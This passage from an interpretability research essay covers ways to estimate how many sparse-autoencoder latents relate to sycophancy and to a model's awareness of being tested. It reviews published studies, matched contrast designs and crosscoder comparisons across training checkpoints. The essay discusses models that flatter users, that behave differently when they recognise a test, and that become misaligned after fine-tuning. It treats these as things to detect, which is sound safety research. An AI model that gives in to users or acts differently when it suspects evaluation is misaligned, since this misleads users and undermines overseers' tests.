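The weighted share is the probability that an active latent, chosen at random, is relevant. Dead latents don't affect it, and neither does splitting a latent into parts that divide up its firing. Giving each latent a weight of ωⱼ·(1 − local fdr) in the numerator provides an estimate without identifying the relevant latents. But the share does change when a dictionary combines concepts in single latents. In the colour and shape example, half of the active latents in the small dictionary are colour latents, but all of those in the wide one include a colour, so the weighted share also rises from 50% to 100%.

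Another measure is the fraction of the activation's variance that lies along relevant directions:

variance fraction = tr(P·Σ) / tr(Σ)

Σ is now the covariance matrix of the activations, tr sums a matrix's diagonal entries, and P projects onto the space spanned by the relevant latents' directions. The result stays the same if a new seed or a split produces different latents that span the same space. It still depends on the text used to measure the variance, and it requires a list of relevant latents. It is also uninformative when there are many relevant latents. GPT-2 small's activations have only 768 dimensions, so 819 relevant directions would almost certainly span the whole space and give a fraction of 100%. In that case it would be better to set the relevant latents to zero and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes.

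A third option avoids the dictionary altogether. It is the smallest number of dimensions, k, that one must remove before a chosen type of classifier can no longer read the property:

k = min{rank(R) : a classifier on (I − R)·x does no better than guessing}

where R projects onto the removed dimensions. Width, seed, splitting and dead latents are all irrelevant to k, and for linear classifiers stretching or rotating the activation space doesn't change it either. However, with linear regression and a property that is simply present or absent, k is never more than 1. The regression has nothing to use if both sides have the same average activation, and removing the single direction d makes the averages equal. One could instead remove the direction that a trained classifier uses, train a new classifier and repeat, which may take many rounds, but the count then depends on the procedure. A nonlinear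 classifier would make k more informative, as would separate labels for several kinds of sycophancy.

These measures can disagree widely. Suppose a model has 768-dimensional activations with a total variance of 400, and it represents agreement with the user by adding 8 units along one direction on half of all tokens. One SAE has 4,096 latents, including a single latent for agreement. Another has 16,384, including 164 for agreement on different topics, each with a direction that combines agreement and a topic. Exactly one of the 164 fires whenever the model represents agreement. No other latents in either SAE are relevant, and both SAEs have 64 active latents per token.

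| Measure | 4,096 latents | 16,384 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of latents | 0.02% | 1.0% |
| Share weighted by firing frequency | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Variance along relevant directions | 4% | 24% |
| Dimensions to remove (linear regression) | 1 of 768 | 1 of 768 |

The share of latents is about 40 times larger in the second dictionary, although the model is the same. The variance fraction rises because the 164 directions also capture variance that belongs to the topics. (The 24% assumes that the rest of the variance is spread evenly over the other dimensions.) The weighted share seems the best replacement for a simple count, because it is still a share and is less sensitive to width. The unweighted share is still useful for comparing properties within one dictionary, where width and seed are the same, although one property may have split more than another.

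### A test with known answers

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so nobody can check an estimated share against the truth. Artificial data could help. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, provide a generator with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Each artificial activation is

a = Σ cᵢ·dᵢ + b

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength and b is a constant. On average about 34 features are active at once, and the most common fire hundreds of times as often as the rarest. Some are correlated, and 10,880 of them belong to 128 trees in which a feature can fire only if its parent does, which is the condition that produces absorption.

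A test of an estimator could go as follows:

1. Choose 819 features, or 5%, and generate two sets of activations. In one set, raise the chosen features' firing probabilities by amounts that range from slight to large.
2. Run the estimator on the true strengths cᵢ, which tests the statistics alone.
3. Train SAEs with several widths and seeds on a mixture of the two sets, and run the estimator on their latents.

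If the second step gives about 5% and the third gives 2% or 12%, the dictionaries cause the difference. The calibration test described earlier can't show this because it plants the effects directly in the latents.

Choosing the 819 features from the 5,504 outside the trees would keep the true share at exactly 5%. Within a tree, raising a parent's firing probability also raises those of all its descendants, and raising one sibling's lowers the others', because two siblings can't fire together. If the 819 were chosen at random from the whole set, about 31% of features would therefore differ at least slightly between the two sides. A second version that chooses them from inside the trees could show how much hierarchy changes the estimate.

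The right answer for latents may also differ from 5%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents because they expect real models to have more features than any dictionary has latents. Such an SAE has too few latents for every feature to have its own. If the planted features were rare, it might have hardly any latents for them, and latents that mix several features would often differ slightly between the two sides. It would therefore be sensible to compare the estimates with the share of latents whose effect size exceeds a stated threshold, which can be measured almost exactly by generating enough data.

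Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built the benchmark to compare SAE designs, and their main experiments measure reconstruction and feature recovery rather than a relevant share. It is unclear whether anyone has since used it to test an estimator of the share. Their results suggest that the third step would be demanding. They used F1 to score how well latents detected their closest features. F1 combines false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best SAEs reached about 0.88, while linear classifiers trained with the right answers averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. Real activations are probably harder still, because they may contain features that are not straight directions, while every feature in the benchmark is one. Success on this data would therefore not prove that an estimator works on a language model, although failure would make it hard to trust there.

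## What has been measured for sycophancy and awareness of being tested

For sycophancy and awareness of being tested, researchers have published the lengths of lists that they cut off at a point they chose, numbers of directions, and rates over prompts and responses. Some of these numbers look like shares of a model's representation, but none of them estimates the share devoted to either property. No published study appears to have run a local fdr analysis of SAE latents for either property.

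### Neurons and attention heads linked to sycophancy

*A Few Bad Neurons* reports the number that looks most like a share, isolating about 3% of the neurons in two Gemma 2 models as the most predictive of sycophancy. It trains a classifier on SAE latents from several layers and uses the SAE's decoder to convert the classifier's weights into one weight per neuron. Starting with the largest weights, it keeps neurons until they account for 20% of the total absolute weight, which takes 3.2% of the neurons in the 2-billion-parameter model and 2.8% in the 9-billion-parameter model.

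The number of neurons selected depends on the 20% cut-off. Even if the weights were random draws from a normal distribution, the same rule would select about 7% of the neurons. The measured figure is lower, which shows that the classifier relied on relatively few neurons, but a classifier can leave many relevant ones unused.

The researchers then retrained only the selected neurons to make the models less sycophantic. In the smaller model, the rate of choosing the answer that suited the user fell from 90% to 50% on philosophical questions but rose from 50% to 80% on political ones. The larger model also improved on philosophy and got worse on politics, although the paper's text describes both as improvements. Guessing between the two answers would also give 50%. The paper does not compare the selected neurons with a random 3% of neurons, so it is hard to tell whether the selected ones matter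 more than others.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked each model's N attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers, by how much their output changed between two kinds of prompt. Pandey did this for sycophancy and for lying, and kept the top √N heads for each. In twelve models, 40% to 87% of the heads on the sycophancy list were also on the lying list. Gemma-2-2B, for example, has 208 heads, so each list had 15, and 13 were on both.

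Those 13 are 6% of the model's heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, the overlap was 57 of 5,120 heads, or 1%. The lower percentage doesn't necessarily mean that larger models devote a smaller share of their heads to sycophancy, because √N is a smaller fraction of N when N is large.

Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophantic answers from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements barely changed. These heads therefore seem to restrain sycophancy, probably by signalling that the user is wrong. Latents could do the same, so a relevant share for sycophancy would include latents that oppose it as well as those that promote it.

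Pandey also compared the top 100 SAE latents for sycophancy and lying in four models. Depending on the model and layer, between 21 and 41 latents were on both lists. This is far more than chance would give, but the tasks could share a larger fraction of their relevant latents than these counts suggest. For example, if the same 400 latents were relevant to both tasks and each list contained a random 100 of them, the lists would have only about 25 in common. Real lists favour the strongest latents, which should increase the overlap, but the overlap could still understate how much the tasks share.

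### Why a compact signal can also be redundant

A few directions can be enough to produce sycophancy without being necessary for it. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a manager asking for approval of a misleading report. The model responded to each as a neutral person and as three sycophantic characters: one who wants harmony, one who flatters to gain approval, and one who fears conflict. They subtracted the neutral activation from each character's activation in the same situation, which removed most of what came from the situation. For each character, they then found the eight directions along which these differences varied most.

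Adding a character's average difference along its eight directions to a neutral run recovered 98% of the change in behaviour for the flatterer, 86% for the harmony-seeker and 40% for the conflict-avoider. To test whether such directions were necessary, the researchers removed a larger set, the top 32, from the character's own run and computed

necessity = (KL_removed − KL_random) / (KL_zeroed − KL_random)

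KL measures how far an edit shifts the model's probabilities for the next token. The three edits are removing those 32 directions, removing 32 random ones, and setting the whole layer to zero. The result was below 0.07 for every character.

Both results can hold if the model stores the same information in several places, as with the two flattery latents described earlier, either of which was enough by itself. Switching on one copy in a neutral run produces the full behaviour, and a classifier can predict flattery perfectly from any one copy, but switching off one copy in a flattering run changes nothing. The results would be the same with three hundred copies, so none of these tests measures how many latents are involved. Counting latents by their association with the behaviour would include every copy, unlike counting them by single ablations.

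The experiment's design is a simple reason to expect redundancy. Jain and colleagues removed the directions only at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time. The earlier tokens still contained the description of the character, and later layers could read it again. Setting a whole layer to zero is also extremely destructive, so a necessity of 0.07 doesn't mean that the directions account for 7% of the sycophancy.

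The researchers chose how many directions to keep, so eight is not the number of dimensions that sycophancy occupies. The edit added the same single vector in every situation. If the full average difference produces the behaviour, one direction is enough to do so.

Pandey found a similar pattern in models with 70 billion parameters. Copying the shared heads' activations from one prompt to another was enough to change the model's response, but disabling the heads had no clear effect, although it did in smaller models.

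### Latents that a model labels as related to sycophancy

Another way to find sycophancy latents is to have a language model read their descriptions. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Enhancing LLM Steering Through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, for Llama-3-8B and an SAE of about 65,000 latents. Their contrast set had 50 pairs, each with the same question followed by a sycophantic answer in one version and the opposite answer in the other. The candidates were the 108 latents whose average activation was higher on the sycophantic side by any amount. GPT-4o-mini classified 8 of these as related to sycophancy, based on their descriptions. The researchers then searched the rest of the SAE for latents with similar descriptions and added 12, for a total of 20.

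Twenty latents are 0.03% of the dictionary, but this is also a selected list. Active null latents are about as likely to differ in one direction as the other, so about 216 of them would produce 108 candidates by chance. A labeller that wrongly accepted 3% of irrelevant candidates would then add about three latents to the list of eight. Wang and colleagues also tuned the number of added latents to get the strongest steering, which may be why the totals for all five behaviours they studied fall between 16 and 20.

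The labels were still useful. Steering with the usual average difference made 20% of the model's answers to 50 open questions sycophantic, compared with 2% without steering. Removing the latents labelled irrelevant and adding the 12 others raised this to 34%. The 12 latents therefore seem to be related to sycophancy, although tuning the steering strengths may also have contributed to the increase.

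Searching descriptions for a keyword is less reliable. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* lists 50 latents per model. The list for Qwen 2.5 includes some plausible ones, such as "people pleasing" and "insincerity or flattery", but the list for Llama 3.1 includes latents described as "presidential", "tragic" and "fans". A search that takes the 50 best matches always returns 50 latents, however many good ones the dictionary has.

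### How often models show awareness of being tested

Most published numbers on awareness of being tested give the share of inputs on which it was detected. The most detailed come from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), in which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The descriptions often get details wrong, but their general themes are more reliable.

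To measure Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript of its responses and generated a description of the activation at each one. A transcript counted as aware if an automated grader found a reference to a test or benchmark in any of the 50 descriptions. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware. On 7 of those 10, the model never said in its responses that it suspected a test.

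The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%, so 4% is only a rough estimate of how often the method raises false alarms.

These are percentages of transcripts, so, like the rates of sycophantic answers, they don't show how many latents are involved. They also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If descriptions were independent, a rate of 20% with 50 tokens would mean about 0.4% of descriptions mentioned a test. Sampling 500 tokens from the same transcripts would raise the rate to about 89%.

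Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates only for comparisons. On an evaluation that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the method found awareness of being tested less often than the model stated it openly, apparently because the sampled tokens missed the relevant passage. The comparisons gave sensible results. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations tried, and steering the model towards or away from a direction representing being tested changed it as expected.

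In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a single direction representing awareness of being tested in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They averaged the difference in activations across 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other telling it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. In each model's best layer, a random test prompt scored as more test-like along this direction than a random real one more than 70% of the time. The method always produces one direction, so it doesn't measure how many dimensions or latents the property involves.

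Although the signal along this direction could be read from the models' activations, it was a poor predictor of what they said. A judge model found no sign of awareness in about 94% or more of each model's responses. The correlation between a prompt's position along the direction and the judge's score stayed below 0.19 in every layer, and in four of the six models its highest value was below that of a random direction. But pushing activations along the direction made the models more often mention being tested.

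*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* also measured how well 37 open models could tell whether a conversation came from a test. The best model ranked a random test conversation above a random real one 71% of the time, compared with 82% for people. This score measures accuracy across conversations, and a model could score well without using many latents. The paper also examined individual latents in a small Gemma model, but most of those with large differences tracked formatting. Any count of evaluation-awareness latents would need to exclude these formatting latents, including a count meant to show whether the number grows during training.

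### How the contrast set decides the answer

Tests and real requests usually differ in format, which is a confound when measuring awareness of being tested. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B that distinguished benchmark questions from ordinary user requests almost perfectly. Devbunova then had a language model rewrite user requests in a benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions. The classifier for layer 24 classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. Rewriting requests in a formal tone without changing their structure had almost no effect.

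Training the classifier on both formats in both contexts reduced the 94.5% to 7.2%. But this doesn't prove that the model represents being tested independently of format. Devbunova's casual "test" prompts were opening lines from a dataset of dialogues, and these lines contain no obvious sign of a test. The classifier may have learned to recognise that dataset and the benchmarks.

The behavioural results suggest a similar problem. When *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* used Devbunova's prompts, the best model's score fell from 71% to 62%, and Gemma-2-9B's fell from 68% to 51%, which is no better than guessing.

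A contrast set that mixes two properties would inflate a relevant share in the same way. Suppose 2% of latents respond to being tested and 20% respond to benchmark formatting, independently of each other. The true relevant share for a comparison of benchmark questions with chat messages would then be about 22%. Someone might estimate this share perfectly and still mistake it for the share for awareness of being tested.

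The sycophancy studies also differ in what they compare. *A Few Bad Neurons* compares correct answers to plain questions with false answers to questions that apply pressure. In one example, the prompt cites an expert panel's unanimous choice of an incorrect art movement. Latents for expert panels, consensus and false statements could all activate differently between these two sets.

Pandey compares users who are wrong with users who are right, using the same template and measuring activations before the model responds. This controls for the presence of an opinion, but it tests whether the user is wrong rather than whether the model gives in. For lying, Pandey compares true and false statements. Both comparisons involve the truth of a claim, which could explain much of the overlap between the heads found for sycophancy and those found for lying. In Gemma-2-2B, the overlap fell from 13 heads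 to 5 when Pandey replaced the lying task with one that didn't involve correctness.

### A matched design for sycophancy

A better contrast set for sycophancy would have four kinds of response, with each control differing from the sycophantic response in one respect:

| Kind of response | Who makes the claim | The claim | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | The user | Wrong | Endorses it |
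| Correction | The user | Wrong | Rejects it |
| Genuine agreement | The user | Right | Endorses it |
| Plain error | Someone outside the conversation | Wrong | Endorses it |

A latent would count as relevant to sycophancy only if its activity on sycophantic responses differed from its activity on each of three controls: corrections, genuine agreement, and plain errors. A latent for the user being wrong should be as active on corrections as on sycophantic responses. Likewise, a latent for agreeing with the user should be as active on genuine agreement, and a latent for endorsing false claims should be as active on plain errors.

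All four kinds should use the same questions, with the correct answer spread evenly across the letters and responses of similar length. Praise needs a separate control, because a response can flatter the user while correcting them. The simplest is to include compliments in the same fraction of each kind.

The questions should also be ones that the model answers correctly when nobody gives an opinion. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, when Gemma-2-9B answered without reasoning first, it adopted a user's wrong suggestion 22% of the time if its own answer had been right and 43% of the time if its own answer had been wrong. Some of the cases where its own answer had been wrong may reflect ignorance more than sycophancy. Ideally, the responses should be sampled from the model itself, because prewritten examples may show how it represents sycophancy it reads rather than sycophancy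 it produces. Errors unrelated to sycophancy might be hard to collect this way.

Three comparisons per latent require a more complicated analysis, because Storey's estimator gives badly wrong results when applied to the largest of a latent's three p-values. If a latent is null in all three comparisons and the p-values are independent, the largest is above 0.5 with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If every latent were like this, the estimated null share would be 175%.

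Instead, one can extend the two-groups model to eight groups, one for each combination of null and relevant across the three comparisons. The probability that a latent is relevant in all three is then

P(all three | z₁, z₂, z₃) = π₁₁₁·f₁₁₁(z₁, z₂, z₃) / f(z₁, z₂, z₃)

where π₁₁₁ is the fraction of latents that are relevant in all three comparisons, f₁₁₁ is the density of their scores, and f is the density for all latents. One minus this probability plays the role of the local fdr, and π₁₁₁ is the relevant share for sycophancy. The three scores all use the same sycophantic responses, so null scores would have correlations of about 0.5 with each other. The model has to include those correlations, or researchers have to divide the sycophantic responses at random among the three comparisons, which makes each comparison noisier.

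This share could be much smaller than one from a looser contrast set, and it can't exceed the smallest share from the three separate comparisons. It might be zero if the model represents sycophancy only through separate latents for agreement and falsehood.

### A matched design for awareness of being tested

For awareness of being tested, researchers could write each task in four ways. A chemistry question might have these versions:

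| | Signs of a test | Signs of real use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | A multiple-choice item with a note about scoring | The same item, from a student who is stuck on homework |
| Chat format | A casual message from someone comparing AI models | The same casual message, from a chemist in a laboratory |

The score for each latent uses differences between the columns within each row. If B and C stand for benchmark and chat format, and T and R for tests and real use, the difference for one task is

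d = ½·[(B_T − B_R) + (C_T − C_R)]

and z is the average of d over all tasks, divided by its standard error. A latent that responds only to format contributes nothing, because B_T equals B_R and C_T equals C_R. The usual comparison, B_T − C_R, would include its whole response. Because every version comes from the same task, a latent for chemistry also cancels, which it would not do if tests and real requests came from different datasets.

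The signs of a test should vary in wording and include indirect ones, such as an implausibly tidy scenario. Otherwise, latents for words like "evaluator" would count as relevant. Such latents can be common. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected latents that were more active on reasoning text and so seemed to represent reasoning. Across their experiments, inserting a few associated tokens into text that contained no reasoning activated 45% to 90% of the selected latents.

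It would be useful to run the same check for both properties by inserting words such as "benchmark" or "you're right" into unrelated text and seeing which latents respond. Testing a random sample of latents, each chosen with probability proportional to its probability of being relevant, would be enough to show what fraction of the estimated share comes from latents that respond to single words.

This design measures how latents respond to signs of a test, which may differ from whether the model concludes that it is being tested. One could instead label responses by whether they mention a test, or by the descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use. Those labels could produce quite different shares, because the direction in Heidari and colleagues' study only weakly tracked the models' statements.

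### What a local fdr analysis would add

Pandey ranked every latent in several dictionaries for both sycophancy and lying, which provides much of the data for a first analysis. Standard errors and a null distribution are still missing. With those, one could estimate the share of latents relevant to each task and the share relevant to both, without depending on lists of 100 latents.

For the 108 candidates in Wang and colleagues' study, the local fdr would help separate two reasons for rejecting a latent. A punctuation latent might differ only by chance in 50 pairs, and its local fdr should then be high. Or it might really be more active on sycophantic answers because of how the answers in the dataset were written. Its local fdr could then be low, and only the latent's description would reveal the problem. GPT-4o-mini labels both cases as noise, although more data would fix a chance difference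 and only a better contrast set would fix one caused by how the answers were written.

The 948 situations in Jain and colleagues' study form matched pairs, and public SAEs exist for the Gemma 2 models. Scoring every SAE latent on those pairs could show whether dozens or thousands of latents differ between a sycophantic character and a neutral one. The characters' instructions also differ in wording, so this would measure the share of latents involved in playing a sycophantic character, which may be larger than the share involved in sycophancy.

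For awareness of being tested, Devbunova's prompts are public and already pair each format with each context. They could be used to quickly compare the share from the usual contrast with the share after controlling for format. If the first were 20% and the second 2%, most of the latents that the usual contrast identifies as relevant would track the format of the prompts. Even the 2% could come from differences between the source datasets, so it would be worth writing the four-version tasks before drawing conclusions about awareness.

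## Whether the share can be compared between stages of training

The most attractive use of a relevant share would be as an early warning. A developer would save checkpoints during training, estimate each one's share of latents relevant to sycophancy or awareness of being tested, and investigate any steady growth. Behavioural tests could miss such growth, because a model may change internally before its answers change, or it may behave well because it recognises the test.

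Some evidence suggests that internal changes can appear before changes in behavior. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad answers. Enough bad answers on one narrow subject make the model malicious on unrelated subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This happened when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. But an SAE latent for a "toxic persona" was already clearly more active at 5% bad answers, when the misalignment score was still 0%. This is encouraging, but it concerns one latent that the researchers had already linked to misalignment, and they compared separate models trained on different mixtures rather than successive checkpoints of one model.

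### Stronger latents look like more latents

In the invented example with 16,384 latents, collecting four times as many responses raised Storey's estimate from 2.6% to 3.7%. Further training can have the same effect. Suppose it doubles the difference that each of the 819 relevant latents shows between sycophantic and other responses, and changes nothing else. Their z-scores then follow N(0,17) instead of N(0,5), as they did with more responses. Only about 106 of them have p-values above 0.5, down from 194, and the estimate again rises to 3.7%.

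No new latent has become relevant. But if someone knew that the first estimate was about half the true share and corrected the second estimate by the same factor, they would conclude that the number of relevant latents had grown from 819 to about 1,150.

The tails of the histogram can help distinguish an increase in the number of relevant latents from an increase in their strength. About 8 latents would have z-scores beyond 6 in either direction if about 330 more latents of the usual strength had become relevant, compared with about 119 if the original 819 had doubled in strength. Storey's estimator doesn't use this information, but adaptive shrinkage uses the whole histogram. If strength had doubled, adaptive shrinkage should, with enough latents, give a share near 5% at both checkpoints and attribute the change to larger effects, as long as its assumption of a single peak at zero holds.

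It would also help to report two of the measures that do not depend on exact zeros: the share of latents with an effect of more than 0.1 standard deviations, and the smallest number of latents that account for half of the total squared effect. If the latents doubled in strength, the share would rise from 2.3% to 3.5%, but the number would stay the same. The number would grow if more latents of the same kind became relevant.

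Changes in the model's behaviour can also affect the size of each sample. Yang and colleagues measured how often OLMo 3 sided with the user. At the rates they found, a sample of 900 responses would contain about 644 sycophantic responses and 256 others at the end of initial training, but 842 and 58 at the end of all training. With only 58 responses in the smaller group, the z-scores would shrink by almost half. If the latents were like those in the example, the estimated share would fall from 2.4% to 1.3% while the model became more sycophantic.

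### A fair comparison of two checkpoints

A sound comparison would go roughly as follows:

1. Write one contrast set of matched pairs, and give both checkpoints exactly the same text, including the responses.
2. For every latent, compute the difference within each pair at each checkpoint, and turn these differences into two z-scores.
3. Estimate the share at each checkpoint with the same null distribution, the same λ and the same minimum firing frequency.
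4. Leave out one template at a time from both checkpoints together, and use the results to compute an interval for the change in the share.
5. Fine-tune the first checkpoint on unrelated data for the same number of steps, and see how much the share changes.
6. Repeat the analysis for a control property, such as formality.

Using the same text for every checkpoint prevents a change in writing style from looking like a change in the model's representations. But prewritten responses may not show how a model represents its own sycophancy, so researchers could run a second analysis on responses each checkpoint writes itself, with equal numbers of sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses.

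The fifth step matters because any training will change some latents. If the share for sycophancy rises by 1.5 percentage points after training on user feedback and by 1.4 points after training on chemistry textbooks, the feedback is probably not responsible. Ideally, researchers would run each fine-tune with several random seeds, because an interval based only on the prompts doesn't account for differences between training runs.

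Even a fair comparison may not be very sensitive. In the example, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, so the standard error of the difference between two independent estimates is about 1.1 points. The true share would have to grow from 5% to about 9%, or by 675 relevant latents, for the comparison to have an even chance of showing a significant increase. Using the same prompts at both checkpoints should make the comparison more sensitive, because the two estimates then share some of their chance variation. A developer who checks 20 checkpoints at the 5% significance level has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the checks are independent, so the threshold for raising an alarm would have to account for the number of checks.

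A share is therefore unlikely to detect a change confined to a few latents. The toxic persona latent was one of 2.1 million, so its rise would not have noticeably changed an estimate for the whole dictionary. Monitoring a list of known latents should work better for such changes, while the share is more promising for small changes spread across hundreds of latents.

### Latents gained and lost

The share can also stay the same while the relevant latents change. Suppose 300 of the 819 latents stop being relevant and 300 others become relevant. The share is 5% at both checkpoints, but training has replaced more than a third of the relevant latents.

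Comparing lists of significant latents would not measure this replacement well. The list in the example, with a local fdr of at most 0.2, contains about 89 relevant latents. If researchers tested the same model twice with different prompts, only about half of those 89 would be on both lists, so the model would appear to have lost about 44 latents and gained about 44 others.

It is better to analyse the two scores of each latent together. The two-groups model then becomes a four-way model, in which a latent is relevant at both checkpoints, gained (relevant only at the second), lost (relevant only at the first) or relevant at neither. The density of the pairs of scores is

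f(z₁, z₂) = π_both·f_both(z₁, z₂) + π_gained·f_gained(z₁, z₂) + π_lost·f_lost(z₁, z₂) + π_neither·f_neither(z₁, z₂)

The share is π_both + π_lost at the first checkpoint and π_both + π_gained at the second, so the net change is π_gained − π_lost. The probability that a particular latent is a gained one again comes from Bayes' rule:

P(gained | z₁, z₂) = π_gained·f_gained(z₁, z₂) / f(z₁, z₂)

The density for latents in the "neither" group has to allow for correlation between a latent's scores at the two checkpoints, because an accidental imbalance in the prompts will give the same null latents high scores at both. A model that treated the two scores as independent would wrongly classify these latents as relevant at both checkpoints. Researchers can estimate the correlation by randomly swapping the labels within pairs, making the same swaps at both checkpoints.

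Strengthening is a problem here too, because a latent whose true effect grows from 0.5 to 3, in units of chance variation, will look gained even though it was relevant all along. Plotting the second score against the first can show whether new relevance or strengthening is more common. Latents that were null at the first checkpoint and relevant at the second form a vertical band around z₁ = 0. Latents that have doubled in strength lie along a sloping line. In the example, the fitted slope is about 1.6 instead of the true 2, because noise in the first score flattens it. When the plot shows mostly a sloping line, it would be safer to define a gained latent as one whose effect has risen above a stated size.

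### One dictionary or several

Comparing the share between checkpoints assumes that a latent means the same thing at both. The simplest way to ensure this is to train one SAE and apply it to every checkpoint, but the SAE will describe the checkpoint it was trained on better than the others. If it was trained on the first checkpoint, features that appear later will have no latents of their own, so gains will be underestimated. If it was trained on the last, losses will be underestimated, because features that have disappeared by then will have no latents. Training the SAE on a mixture of activations from all the checkpoints seems a reasonable compromise.

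A fixed dictionary works only while the model's feature directions stay roughly the same. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) followed features through 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Around step 1,000 of 143,000, most features turned so sharply that their directions before and after were nearly perpendicular. They then turned more slowly, and their final directions still resembled those from just after step 1,000. One dictionary could therefore be adequate for a short fine-tune but would fail across early training. If the SAE's error contains 10% of the contrast at one checkpoint and 30% at the next, the dictionary is missing part of what changed.

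The second option is to train a separate SAE for each checkpoint and match the latents afterwards. *sparse features through time* does this for checkpoints of Pythia-70M and reports that matching succeeds, with simpler features appearing earlier in training. But SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds learn different latents. For the two seeds that Paulo and Belrose compared, a naive comparison would count 58% of the latents as lost and replaced by new ones. Researchers who use this method should first match two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint, to see how much apparent change comes from the SAEs alone.

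### Crosscoders

The third option is a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. If xₖ is the activation at checkpoint k for a given token, then

f = σ(Σ Eₖ·xₖ + b)

x̂ₖ = Dₖ·f + cₖ

where the sum runs over all checkpoints. Each latent has a single activation but a different direction for each checkpoint, which is its column in Dₖ. The length of that column, called the decoder norm, shows how strongly the latent contributes at checkpoint k. A norm near zero means that the crosscoder makes no use of the latent there.

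Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders of this kind with up to 98,304 latents. Some features existed before training and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and, once formed, usually lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. More complex features tended to peak later, although the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100.

A model can change how it does a task without getting noticeably better at it, so comparing only its behaviour between stages of training can miss changes in its representation. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three models with about a billion parameters each. Pythia's accuracy at making verbs agree with their subjects rose from near chance to above 90% by the time it had read 4 billion tokens, then stayed level up to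 286 billion. They used gradients to estimate how much each latent contributed to the right answer. Among the 100 latents that contributed most, many mattered mainly at 4 billion tokens or mainly at 286 billion.

Their multilingual results show that a share could also fall as a model improves. An early checkpoint of BLOOM had separate latents for some grammatical patterns in particular languages, while later checkpoints had more latents that worked across languages. If a model replaced six latents for flattery, one for each of six languages, with a single latent that covered all six languages, the count would fall even though the model would recognise flattery at least as well as before.

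Crosscoders have biases of their own, and the older ones tend to exaggerate change. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. Most of the 3,176 latents that looked new in a standard crosscoder were already present in the original model. They looked new because their decoder norm for the original model was close to zero.

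The cause is the standard penalty, which multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of its decoder norms:

penalty = Σ fᵢ·(‖D₁,ᵢ‖ + ‖D₂,ᵢ‖)

Suppose both models represent flattery in the same way. The crosscoder can use one latent with a direction in each model, or two latents that fire together, one for each model. The penalty is the same for both solutions, so nothing discourages the second. Under the four-way model, one latent would then count as lost and another as gained, even though the representation had not changed. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling. They also describe complete shrinkage, in which a latent is weaker in the original model and the penalty reduces its norm there to zero.

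To detect both problems, they measured how well a rescaled copy of each latent's contribution to the chat model fitted the original model's activations. They then tried a BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch of text and does not penalise decoder norms. Representing one feature with two latents now uses up two of those activations, so training favours using only one. Most of the latents that this crosscoder assigned to the chat model alone passed the test. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK crosscoders for the same reason.

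BatchTopK can err in the other direction. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that frequent features shared by both models take up most of the limited slots for active latents, so the crosscoder misses the small changes made by narrow fine-tuning. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to force 10% of the latents to have the same direction in both models so that they absorb what the models share. Kassem and colleagues instead reserve 80% of the dictionary for latents that may differ, and add a loss term for predicting the difference between the two models' activations. Their method found latents that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten test models, compared with six for the shared-direction remedy. It suits a search for specific latents, but a share computed from its dictionary would depend heavily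 on the choice to reserve 80%.

Kassem and colleagues also ran their method on two identical copies of a Llama model. A latent's relative norm is its decoder norm in one model divided by the sum of its decoder norms in both, so it should be 0.5 for identical copies. The reserved latents had values between 0.492 and 0.506. This is a useful check that the method doesn't find differences where none exist, but it is easy to pass because identical models produce identical activations. Comparing two models fine-tuned on different unrelated data would show how much the norms vary after ordinary training.

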